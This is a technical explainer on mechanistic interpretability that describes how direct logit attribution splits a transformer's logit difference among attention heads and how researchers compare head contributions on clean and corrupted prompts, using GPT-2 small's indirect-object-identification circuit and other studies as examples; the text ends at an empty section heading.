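# Comparing attention-head attribution on clean and corrupted inputs in transformer circuits

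## Attention heads, circuits and paired prompts

Comparing attention-head attribution on clean and corrupted inputs is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt it handles well (the clean prompt) and on a copy with some chosen piece of information removed or swapped (the corrupted prompt). Attention heads are the many small units in the model that carry information between positions in the text. For each head, the researcher calculates how much it added to the right answer's score in each run, then takes the difference. Some heads add much less on the corrupted prompt, or lower the right answer's score, while others barely change. The method applies to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and depends on their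 output scores being very nearly a sum of separate contributions.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word or first name is usually a single token, a rare word several. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

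$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The right-hand side is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's score minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The two names are equally probable when the difference is 0, and "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John" when it is 3.

Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the subtraction also cancels the effect of components that merely establish that a name should come next, since such components raise both names' logits about equally. A fixed preference for one name remains, and only averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes it. In Nanda's example, this bias raised "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary", when the total difference was about 3.

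The residual stream connects the tokens to the logits. It holds one vector for each token position (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, the model in the running example), which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them. A layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits.

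Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. Apart from the rescaling, then, every logit is a sum of terms, one for each head, each MLP and the starting vector. A head's term is its direct logit attribution (DLA), which is its direct contribution to a logit or logit difference, excluding its effects through later components. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their toy models, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. In a full model, the contributions still add up, but the rescaling factor depends on all the components at once, which complicates the attribution.

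### What an attention head does

The arithmetic inside a head has two separable halves. At each position the head computes a query vector, and for that position and every earlier one a key vector. Where a query and a key match well, the position with that key gets a large weight. The weights going out from one position sum to 1, and together they form the attention pattern, which decides where the head reads. Two further matrices decide what it writes. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts some of the information in the vector at each source position, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted mix into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream:

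$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at source position $j$ as the head receives it, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. Two heads with identical attention patterns can write different vectors. One head can also write different vectors on two prompts, either because its attention weights have moved to another token or because the residual stream at the same token has changed.

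Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none receives another's output. Across layers, an earlier head's output can alter a later head's queries, keys or values. A head can therefore have a large effect on the answer while adding almost nothing to the logits directly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports such a case in a Gemma model working on mathematics problems, where late heads had zero direct attribution but removing them still shifted the answer through later MLPs.

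### Circuits, and why researchers compare two runs

Since heads depend on one another in this way, researchers look for circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treated a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is then a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers test whether it is responsible by disabling everything outside the subgraph and checking whether the model still performs the task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, include that test in their definition of a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance.

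It is hard to identify a circuit from a single run because the activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". While processing it, a model represents that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. An active head could be processing any of these. Running the model on "The Louvre is in" as well changes only the landmark, so any differences between the two runs relate to the landmark.

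The same selectivity means that a paired comparison can miss components the model depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. This comparison reveals components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that detect only that the answer should be a country, because those behave the same way in both runs. Results from a paired comparison therefore apply only to the particular difference between the two prompts, and a researcher who wants to find the country components has to write a different pair.

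### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the paired comparison's present form comes from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object (IO), and "John" is the subject (S), whose first and second occurrences they label S1 and S2. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in single-token first names, places and objects so that each grammatical role always fell at the same position within a template.

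GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56 (a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one), and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy of 79.7%. The gap is probably due to different scoring, since it is easier for the right name to outscore one other name than every other token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that the right name's average probability was only 49%.

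A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted the heads into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | copy information about S one position forward |
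| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | attend to the token after S1 and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final token | attend to S2 and steer the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final token | attend to IO and raise its logit |
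| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final token | attend to names and lower the logit of the name attended to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final token | take over the copying when the name movers are disabled |

Some accounts of the circuit list only two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. They omit heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues called "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention is more spread out.

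In the example sentence, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. At "to", the S-inhibition heads use this signal to change the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

The evidence is strongest at the output end of the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with the one it made on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this for the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and rose sharply for 10.7 and 11.10. The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more weight one of them put on a name, the more its output favoured that name (a correlation above 0.81). To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through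 each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the position signal contributed more to the change. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) rechecked the link between these heads and the name movers with a different technique. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to the name movers' keys, as the original account predicts.

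Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their account is incomplete. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when they disabled everything outside the 26-head circuit. But when they searched for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found some that left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, nearly the size of the whole effect. They also studied the MLPs little, although disabling every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

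Later work has also weakened the case for a single circuit for the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether the first clause named the indirect object or the subject first, and head 9.9 used different incoming signals in each group to perform its function. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five other models and extracted 75 circuits that differed in their connections but, as far as they could test, computed the same thing. The table is best read as one well-supported description of GPT-2 small on one family of sentences.

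The method comes from work on IOI, but IOI is no longer at the forefront of research using it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) ran the task on six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The original circuit now serves mainly as a test bed. *ObserverBench* (2026), for example, uses the circuit's three groups of name movers to check whether methods that predict the effect of removing heads also lead to good choices about which heads to remove. The prompts also don't have to come from templates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Wikipedia text with copies containing typos, substituted words or shuffled tokens, and tracked the response of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

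### What moves and what holds

A researcher with two runs in hand has two questions. Which heads' contributions to the answer move when the prompt changes, and which hold?

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models prompts with several worked examples of a rule, such as an unfamiliar operator that stands for addition. In the corrupted version of each prompt, one example followed a different rule. For each head, they measured how much its support for the correct rule over the other rule fell from the clean prompt to the corrupted prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the largest falls were mostly in late layers. Because attribution does not guarantee causal influence, they then disabled those heads to test whether they caused the models' errors.

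The second question gets less attention and is harder to answer. A head's contribution may stay the same across the two prompts because the head plays no part in the behaviour, or because it handles something both prompts share, like the country component in the Merkel and Biden pair.

Whether a head's attribution changes between the clean and corrupted runs can also depend on how the researcher scores them. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped names this way in 500 IOI prompts. The name movers gave the indirect object an average weight of 0.58 on the clean prompts, and they kept the same pattern on the corrupted ones, with the roles of the two names exchanged. A name mover that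 raised "Mary" in the first run therefore raises "John" in the second. If the researcher scores both runs by "Mary" minus "John", as *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does by holding the clean prompt's names fixed, the head's contribution changes sign. If the researcher instead scores each run by its own right answer minus its own wrong one, the head's contribution should hardly change.

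## How a head's direct contribution to the output is computed

The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" gives one score for the whole model. Direct logit attribution divides that score among the components that produced it. It uses the vector at the final token, where the model makes its prediction, and requires one forward pass per prompt, without altering anything inside the model.

### From the residual stream to one number per head

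After the last layer, the residual stream at the final token is a sum:

$$x = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l + b$$

Here $e$ encodes the token and its position, $a_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at that position, $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $b$ is the sum of the constant vectors that attention layers add. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) treats the simplest case, a one-layer model without MLPs, where the stream is the embeddings plus the head outputs.

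GPT-2 small applies layer normalisation to the sum before computing the logits. It subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. (Qwen and Llama models divide by the root mean square instead, and don't subtract the mean or add a bias.) Subtracting the mean and multiplying by fixed gains are linear operations, so they can be applied to the sum or to each part with the same result. But $\sigma$ depends on all the parts at once. DLA therefore takes the value of $\sigma$ from the run being analysed and treats it as a constant, so that every component is divided by the same number and the parts still add up to the whole.

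The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is the projection of the normalised stream on the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", plus any constants. Multiplying the gains $\gamma$ into that difference, entry by entry, gives the answer direction:

$$w = \gamma \odot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

A head's direct contribution is the projection of its output on this direction, divided by the scale:

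$$\text{DLA}_h = \frac{\bar{w} \cdot a_h}{\sigma}$$

The bar means that the average of $w$'s entries has been subtracted from each of them.

In a made-up example, a model's residual stream has only three entries. A head writes $(2, 1, -1)$, the answer direction is $(1, 0, -1)$ and the scale is 2. The products of matching entries are 2, 0 and 1, which sum to 3. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5, so the head adds 1.5 logits to "Mary" relative to "John".

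Layer normalisation would also have subtracted the mean. The mean of the head's output is 2/3, so the centred output is $(4/3, 1/3, -5/3)$, and its projection on the answer direction is still 3. Subtracting a constant from every entry of the output changes the projection by that constant times the sum of the direction's entries, which is zero here. Centring does change the score when the direction's entries don't sum to zero. With $(1, 0, 0)$, for example, the head would score 1 without centring and 0.67 with it. Centring the direction once has the same effect as centring every head's output separately, which is why the bar in the formula is over $w$.

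Leaving out the gains can also change the result. If they were $(1, 1, 2)$ in this example, the raw difference between the unembedding vectors would be $(1, 0, -0.5)$, and projecting the head's output on it would give 1.25 instead of 1.5. Researchers usually multiply the gains into the unembedding matrix beforehand, which they call folding in the normalisation weights. Kniazev and Fijalkow did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) to find how strongly individual MLP neurons promoted particular moves in a model trained on Sudoku.

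Published formulas often omit normalisation. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, write a component's contribution as just its output times the unembedding vector. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) states that its decomposition ignores layer normalisation. Omitting only the division multiplies every head's value by the same factor, so the ranking of heads within one run does not change. Omitting the gains can reorder the heads. The division also matters when comparing two runs, because the scale it divides by usually differs between prompts.

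The bias terms belong to no particular head. The final normalisation's bias adds a fixed amount to the logit difference for a given pair of names, regardless of the scale. Each attention layer's output bias gets its own term, which is divided by the scale. Many models also add a bias to each head's value vectors. Since the attention weights sum to 1, that bias produces the same output wherever the head attends, so a researcher can assign it to the head or to the layer as long as the choice is the same for both runs.

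### Checking that the parts add up

Every component's contribution, plus the bias terms, should add up to the model's logit difference. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this on prompts where a model must work out from examples which made-up label, such as "foo" or "bar", goes with which class of sentence. The sum differed from the model's value by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A nat is the unit of a difference in log probability, and so of a logit difference.) The average logit difference on their twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats, so the error is small but not negligible. Most of it is probably due to rounding, since they ran the models in a 16-bit number format.

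A large mismatch usually means that the researcher forgot a bias, left out the gains or read the vector at the wrong position. A close match shows only that the calculation was done correctly. It is not evidence that removing a head would change the answer by the head's DLA, because removing the head would also change the scale.

As an extreme case, suppose a head's output points in exactly the same direction as the rest of the stream and supplies a fifth of its length, and the logit difference is 5 with no bias terms (these numbers are also invented). DLA credits the head with 1 logit. But removing the head would shorten the stream and reduce the scale by the same fifth, so the logit difference would still be 5.

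*READ* (2026) makes this objection for a video model. Projecting each block's output on the plain classifier vector reproduced the logit exactly, but also credited parts of the input that only lengthened the stream. Of the readout direction, 32–44% could not affect the logit. *READ* instead uses a direction averaged over the path along which each block's output enters the stream. This is closer to what affects the logit, but more complicated than using one fixed direction for every component.

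*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small by comparing each head's DLA with its true direct effect, meaning its effect on the output that does not pass through any later component. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30–66%). In a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation, DLA matched the direct effect exactly. The comparison used the logit of the single correct token, so the error for the difference between two names' logits could be larger or smaller. Still, an error of this size is a good reason to treat DLA as an exact division of one run's score but only a rough estimate of what removing a head would do.

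### Splitting a head's value by source token

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its DLA divides in the same way:

$$\text{DLA}_h = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\;\, \bar{w} \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j}{\sigma}$$

Each term is the attention weight on one source token multiplied by the effect that the vector read from that token has on the answer. In the three-entry example, suppose the head's output of $(2, 1, -1)$ is the sum of $(2.2, 0.5, -1.4)$ from "Mary" and $(-0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$ from "John". The first part contributes 1.8 logits and the second −0.3, which add up to the same 1.5. On a corrupted prompt, the two parts might contribute 1.2 and 0.3 logits, which would leave the head's total unchanged even though both parts had changed.

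Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda introduced the split in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) to study how models recall facts. They ran Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and compared each head's contribution from the subject (the Colosseum) with its contribution from the relation (being in a country). They called a head a subject head when the average contribution from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, and a relation head when the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads. Among the ten heads with the largest DLA on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

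A researcher who looked only at a mixed head's total would see one head supporting "Italy". The split shows two contributions, one from "Colosseum" that favours Italy in particular and one from the words about countries that favours many countries. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

A larger limitation is that the split identifies the position a head read from, but the information may have started at a different position. Earlier layers move information between tokens, and in this study a good deal of information about the subject had reached the relation's tokens before the heads read them. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse in longer prompts. It also affects *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, which sums the terms over whole spans of text to compare two sources of input, because one span's total can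 include information that an earlier layer brought in from the other span.

For the pieces to add up, the calculation has to divide each one by the whole stream's scale. The appendix of *Summing Up the Facts* writes the normalisation around each piece separately, which can cause errors, because taken literally it would divide each piece by its own size. A footnote elsewhere in the paper says that the normalisation reduces to a scaling factor.

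### Attributing a logit, a logit difference or a log probability

If a researcher attributes only the logit of "Mary", a head can score highly without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, which compares the right answer with a typical token.

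The logit difference removes the same uniform shift and also makes clear which alternative the answer is being compared with. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses it because it equals the difference in log probabilities, which also lets researchers mix the two measures. Bhardia and colleagues gave models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They measured the effect of their interventions as the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" and scored individual neurons on the "Yes" minus "No" direction, so both results are on the same scale.

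Using a logit difference as the score can hide a head's contribution to the right answer. In the factual-recall study, relation heads supplied 24% of the right answer's centred logit, compared with 18% for subject heads, 27% for mixed heads and 30% for MLPs. These figures leave out several components that lowered the right answer's logit. If the score were "Italy" minus "Spain", a relation head that raised both countries' logits equally would score zero on both prompts, so it would appear stable even if its contribution to each logit had changed.

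The log probability of "Mary" on its own cannot be divided exactly among heads, because it is the logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary, and that logarithm isn't linear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Mary" has a probability of 0.4, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.5, and a head adds 2 to the logits of both names. The probability of "Mary" rises to 0.70, a gain of 0.57 in log probability. If the two names had held all the probability to begin with, the same head output would have produced no gain. The head's share therefore depends on the other components' outputs. Log probability is a reasonable measure of the whole model's performance, but a logit difference is better for dividing credit among heads.

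### Outputs that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution does not measure a head's effects through later components, even when a later component cancels what the head wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example of this cancellation in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

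To follow a head's output through the network, they measured how much of it was still present in the stream at each later point. For a stream vector $a$ and a head output $b$, their projection ratio is

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. On 300 random samples of the training data, the ratio for head 0.2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output.

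Opposite outputs could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the later heads' outputs depended on the earlier head's. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the six heads' value input but left that output in the residual stream. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the opposing outputs almost vanished. The six heads were therefore taking head 0.2's output as input and adding a negative copy of it to the stream. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so other components seem to be involved too.

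They then looked at how this affects DLA. For 30 random samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position and attributed the logit difference between them. They compared head 0.2's contribution with that of the six erasing heads, counting only the portion of the erasing heads' output that depended on head 0.2. The two contributions were strongly negatively correlated ($r = -0.70$), and the slope of the fitted line implied that the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution. The erasing heads also write other things, so their ordinary DLA may not mirror head 0.2's as closely.

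Janiak and colleagues looked for prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors lined up with head 0.2's usual output, then wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural next token.

| Text before the prediction | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
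| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition, up to "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

DLA gave head 0.2 a substantial share of the credit on all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length. Its DLA stayed about the same, so its direct contribution to the word "bottom" didn't depend on whether the text mentioned a cupboard. When they did the same with four other heads that had high DLA on these prompts, those heads' contributions changed sharply.

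The replacement shows that the head's contribution does not depend on the sentence. Such a contribution could still affect the output, since a head could promote "bottom" by the same amount in every sentence. Only the erasure measurements show that most of this contribution is gone before the output. This evidence comes from one head in one small model. The risk of erasure should be greatest for early heads, whose output passes through many layers before it reaches the logits, and smaller for late heads such as GPT-2 small's name movers.

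Comparing two runs changes how erasure shows up. A head's attribution shift is its direct logit attribution (DLA) on the corrupted prompt minus its DLA on the clean prompt. Head 0.2's contribution barely responded to its input, so its shift would be close to zero. The subtraction removes the false credit, but the head might then look like a stable part of the behaviour even though it has almost no net effect on the answer.

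An erased output that does vary with the prompt causes the opposite problem. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 logit on the clean prompt and 2.0 on the corrupted one, while the heads that erase it contribute −0.9 and −1.8. The shifts of +1.0 and −0.9 both look important, but their combined effect on the answer's logit is only +0.1. Adding the contributions of the writing head and its erasing heads before taking the difference shows the cancellation, but only if the researcher has looked for erasing heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out. They also recommend checking DLA results with activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.

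### DLA alongside controls

Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku work shows how a DLA result can be tested. Their eight-layer model has one token for every combination of cell and digit, so each logit represents a possible move. Over 6,400 puzzles, they found middle-layer heads that concentrated on particular rows, columns or boxes. According to DLA, these heads lowered the logits of digits already present in their region and raised those of missing digits. Because the heads are in the middle of the network, later layers could have undone these effects.

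Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three specialised heads with its average over 1,280 held-out puzzles. For the head that covers columns 4 to 6, the logits of illegal moves in those columns rose by 1.426 on average, with a standard error of 0.004. In a matching control region outside the head's specialism, they fell by 0.170, with a standard error of 0.002. The other two heads gave rises of 1.690 and 0.937 in their own regions and small falls elsewhere. The control region rules out the possibility that disturbing any head makes illegal moves more likely in general. The standard errors are small because there are so many puzzles, and they don't measure how typical the three selected heads are of the rest.

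Gao and Gao used direct logit attribution (DLA) to compare paired prompts. In Qwen3-4B, attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66 of the 0.68-nat preference for the correct label, attention in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. On matched prompts with the sentence classes flipped, the preference fell by 1.33 nats, enough to reverse it. Attention in layers 30–35 accounted for −1.12 of that shift and attention in layers 21–29 for −0.36, while the late MLPs offset it by +0.25. Half of the heads' shift came from 14 heads, but it took 46 to reach 80%.

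The earlier group of heads mattered more than its share of the direct contribution suggests. Disabling twenty of its heads worsened performance by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55–0.95), while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The earlier heads collect the label information, but later components write much of it into the logits, so direct logit attribution (DLA) counts that part as the later components' contribution.

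Gao and Gao also used the attributions to predict the effect of disabling the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers. If those contributions simply added up, the preference should have fallen by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with an interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24, which they counted as weak support.

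## Choosing the corrupted input and the answer tokens

Whether an attention head changes or stays stable depends on the corruption. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian translation, which changes the language but perhaps not how the model recalls the fact. Replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" changes which fact about the landmark the model has to recall. A head that tracks language should change between the English and Italian prompts but not between the city and country prompts.

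Small differences in the edit can change which heads respond. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and moves the right answer from the first name in the sentence to the second. Exchanging the two names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") also makes "John" the right answer, but keeps it in first place. Name movers should respond in the same way to both edits, but the S-inhibition heads should respond differently because the position signal they send changes only when the answer moves.

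### What each kind of corruption changes

**Swapping a detail** in the prompt makes a different answer correct. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement. To study factual recall, they collected 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used each prompt in a pair as the clean one in turn. Both prompts are ordinary sentences that the model can complete, so a head that works the same way on both should support the new answer about as strongly as it supported the old one.

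**Removing the deciding information** leaves no single right answer. Wang and colleagues did this with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They disabled heads by substituting their average output on such sentences. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved what those sentences share, including the fact that one name occurs twice. A name mover can still copy names from the three-name prompt, but its contribution to "Mary" minus "John" should be close to zero even if it works normally, because neither name is in the prompt. A milder edit keeps both names and replaces only the second mention of the repeated one ("Alice gave a drink to"), so a name mover's contribution should be split between "Mary" and "John".

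**Gaussian noise** consists of random numbers added to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda scaled it to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and results can depend heavily on that choice. The noisy embedding corresponds to no word, so the corrupted run has no correct answer of its own. If noise on the second "John" only hid the name, a name mover should divide its support between the two names, much as it would with "Alice" in that position.

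**Harmless damage** includes typos, deleted words and irrelevant additions that leave the right answer unchanged. For example, "Mary" is still correct if "store" becomes "stroe". After such damage, a working head should contribute about the same as it did on the clean input. A large shift suggests that the head, or an earlier component it depends on, is sensitive to the damage.

The type of corruption also matters. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a blog post by emilyzfliu, compares GPT-2 small's attention on clean and corrupted Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. Random character edits mostly concentrated the heads' attention on fewer positions, while shuffling tokens mostly spread it out. The passages had no designated answer, so the results show how attention responds to corruption but not whether any head's support for an answer changed.

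### Keeping the prompts aligned

DLA uses only a head's output at the final token, so a researcher can compare its total contribution on prompts of different lengths. Comparing the contributions from individual source tokens is harder, because each token in one prompt needs a counterpart in the other. Patching one position at a time has the same requirement. Deleting a word also shifts every later token to a new position, which adds a second difference between the prompts. Replacing the word with a neutral one of the same token length keeps the later tokens in place.

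The clean and corrupted inputs must have the same number of tokens, which limits the choice of prompts. In arithmetic prompts, Zhang and Nanda used numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the tokeniser splits large numbers into several tokens. For a task about dates, they excluded years that did not split into two two-digit tokens.

Typos are especially awkward because changing one letter can turn one token into several. In emilyzfliu's comparison, early-layer activations for lightly damaged text had a cosine similarity to the clean activations of at most about 0.7 after character edits and about 0.95 after token substitution or shuffling. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.) Some of the gap may come from comparing positions that no longer hold the same text, a problem the post acknowledges.

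When equal lengths are impractical, researchers can match positions by their role in the sentence. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, sorts positions into those before, at and after the altered word and averages within each group. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible. When the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar word exists, they accept Gaussian noise, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

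### Fixed-answer and answer-following comparisons

The researcher also has to choose which answer tokens to score. A fixed-answer comparison scores both runs on the clean prompt's answer tokens. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* measures the corrupted run against the clean prompt's correct answer. An answer-following comparison scores each run on the correct answer to its own prompt.

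Suppose a name mover contributes +2.0 logits to "Mary" minus "John" on the clean prompt (all the head contributions in this part of the section are invented). When the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the head attends to "John" instead and copies it equally strongly. It now contributes −2.0 to "Mary" minus "John" and +2.0 to "John" minus "Mary". The head looks reversed in the fixed-answer comparison, where its attribution shifts by −4.0, and stable in the answer-following comparison, where the shift is 0.

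A head that favours "Mary" by 2.0 logits regardless of the sentence gives the opposite result. Its score stays at +2.0 in the fixed-answer comparison but falls from +2.0 to −2.0 in the answer-following comparison. The first comparison therefore shows whether a head's effect on particular words changed, while the second shows whether its support for the right answer changed.

When the two names merely exchange roles, each score on the corrupted prompt is the other with its sign reversed. A researcher can therefore separate a head's two tendencies from either comparison. If $c$ and $k$ are its fixed-answer scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

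$$t = \frac{c-k}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{c+k}{2}$$

where $t$ is the part that follows the right answer and $p$ is the constant preference for "Mary" over "John". The name mover has $t = 2.0$ and $p = 0$, while the head that always favours "Mary" has $t = 0$ and $p = 2.0$. A head that scores +2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one has some of each, with $t = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole model. When Gao and Gao flipped the sentence classes, the model's preference for the original label fell by almost exactly twice its clean value. Fixed-answer scoring should produce this drop if the model follows the new examples as well as it followed the old ones.

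The table gives the expected scores for the invented name mover, assuming it copies equally strongly in every run and the normalisation scale does not change.

| Corruption | Names in the corrupted prompt | Fixed-answer score | Answer-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary and John …, John | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Roles swapped | Mary and John …, Mary | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| New names in the same roles | Alice and Bob …, Bob | about 0 | +2.0 |
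| Repetition removed | Mary and John …, Alice | about 0 | undefined |
| Three unrelated names | Alice and Bob …, Carol | about 0 | undefined |
| Noise on the second "John" | Mary and John …, (noise) | about 0 if the noise hides the name completely | undefined |
| Typo in "store" | Mary and John …, John | +2.0 | +2.0 |

A fixed-answer score near zero is ambiguous. The head may be strongly supporting "Alice", as it could with "Alice and Bob …, Bob", which the score for "Mary" minus "John" doesn't measure, or there may be no right answer to support, as with "Alice and Bob …, Carol". If the corrupted prompt has its own answer, scoring that answer too removes the ambiguity.

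### Gaussian noise compared with token replacement

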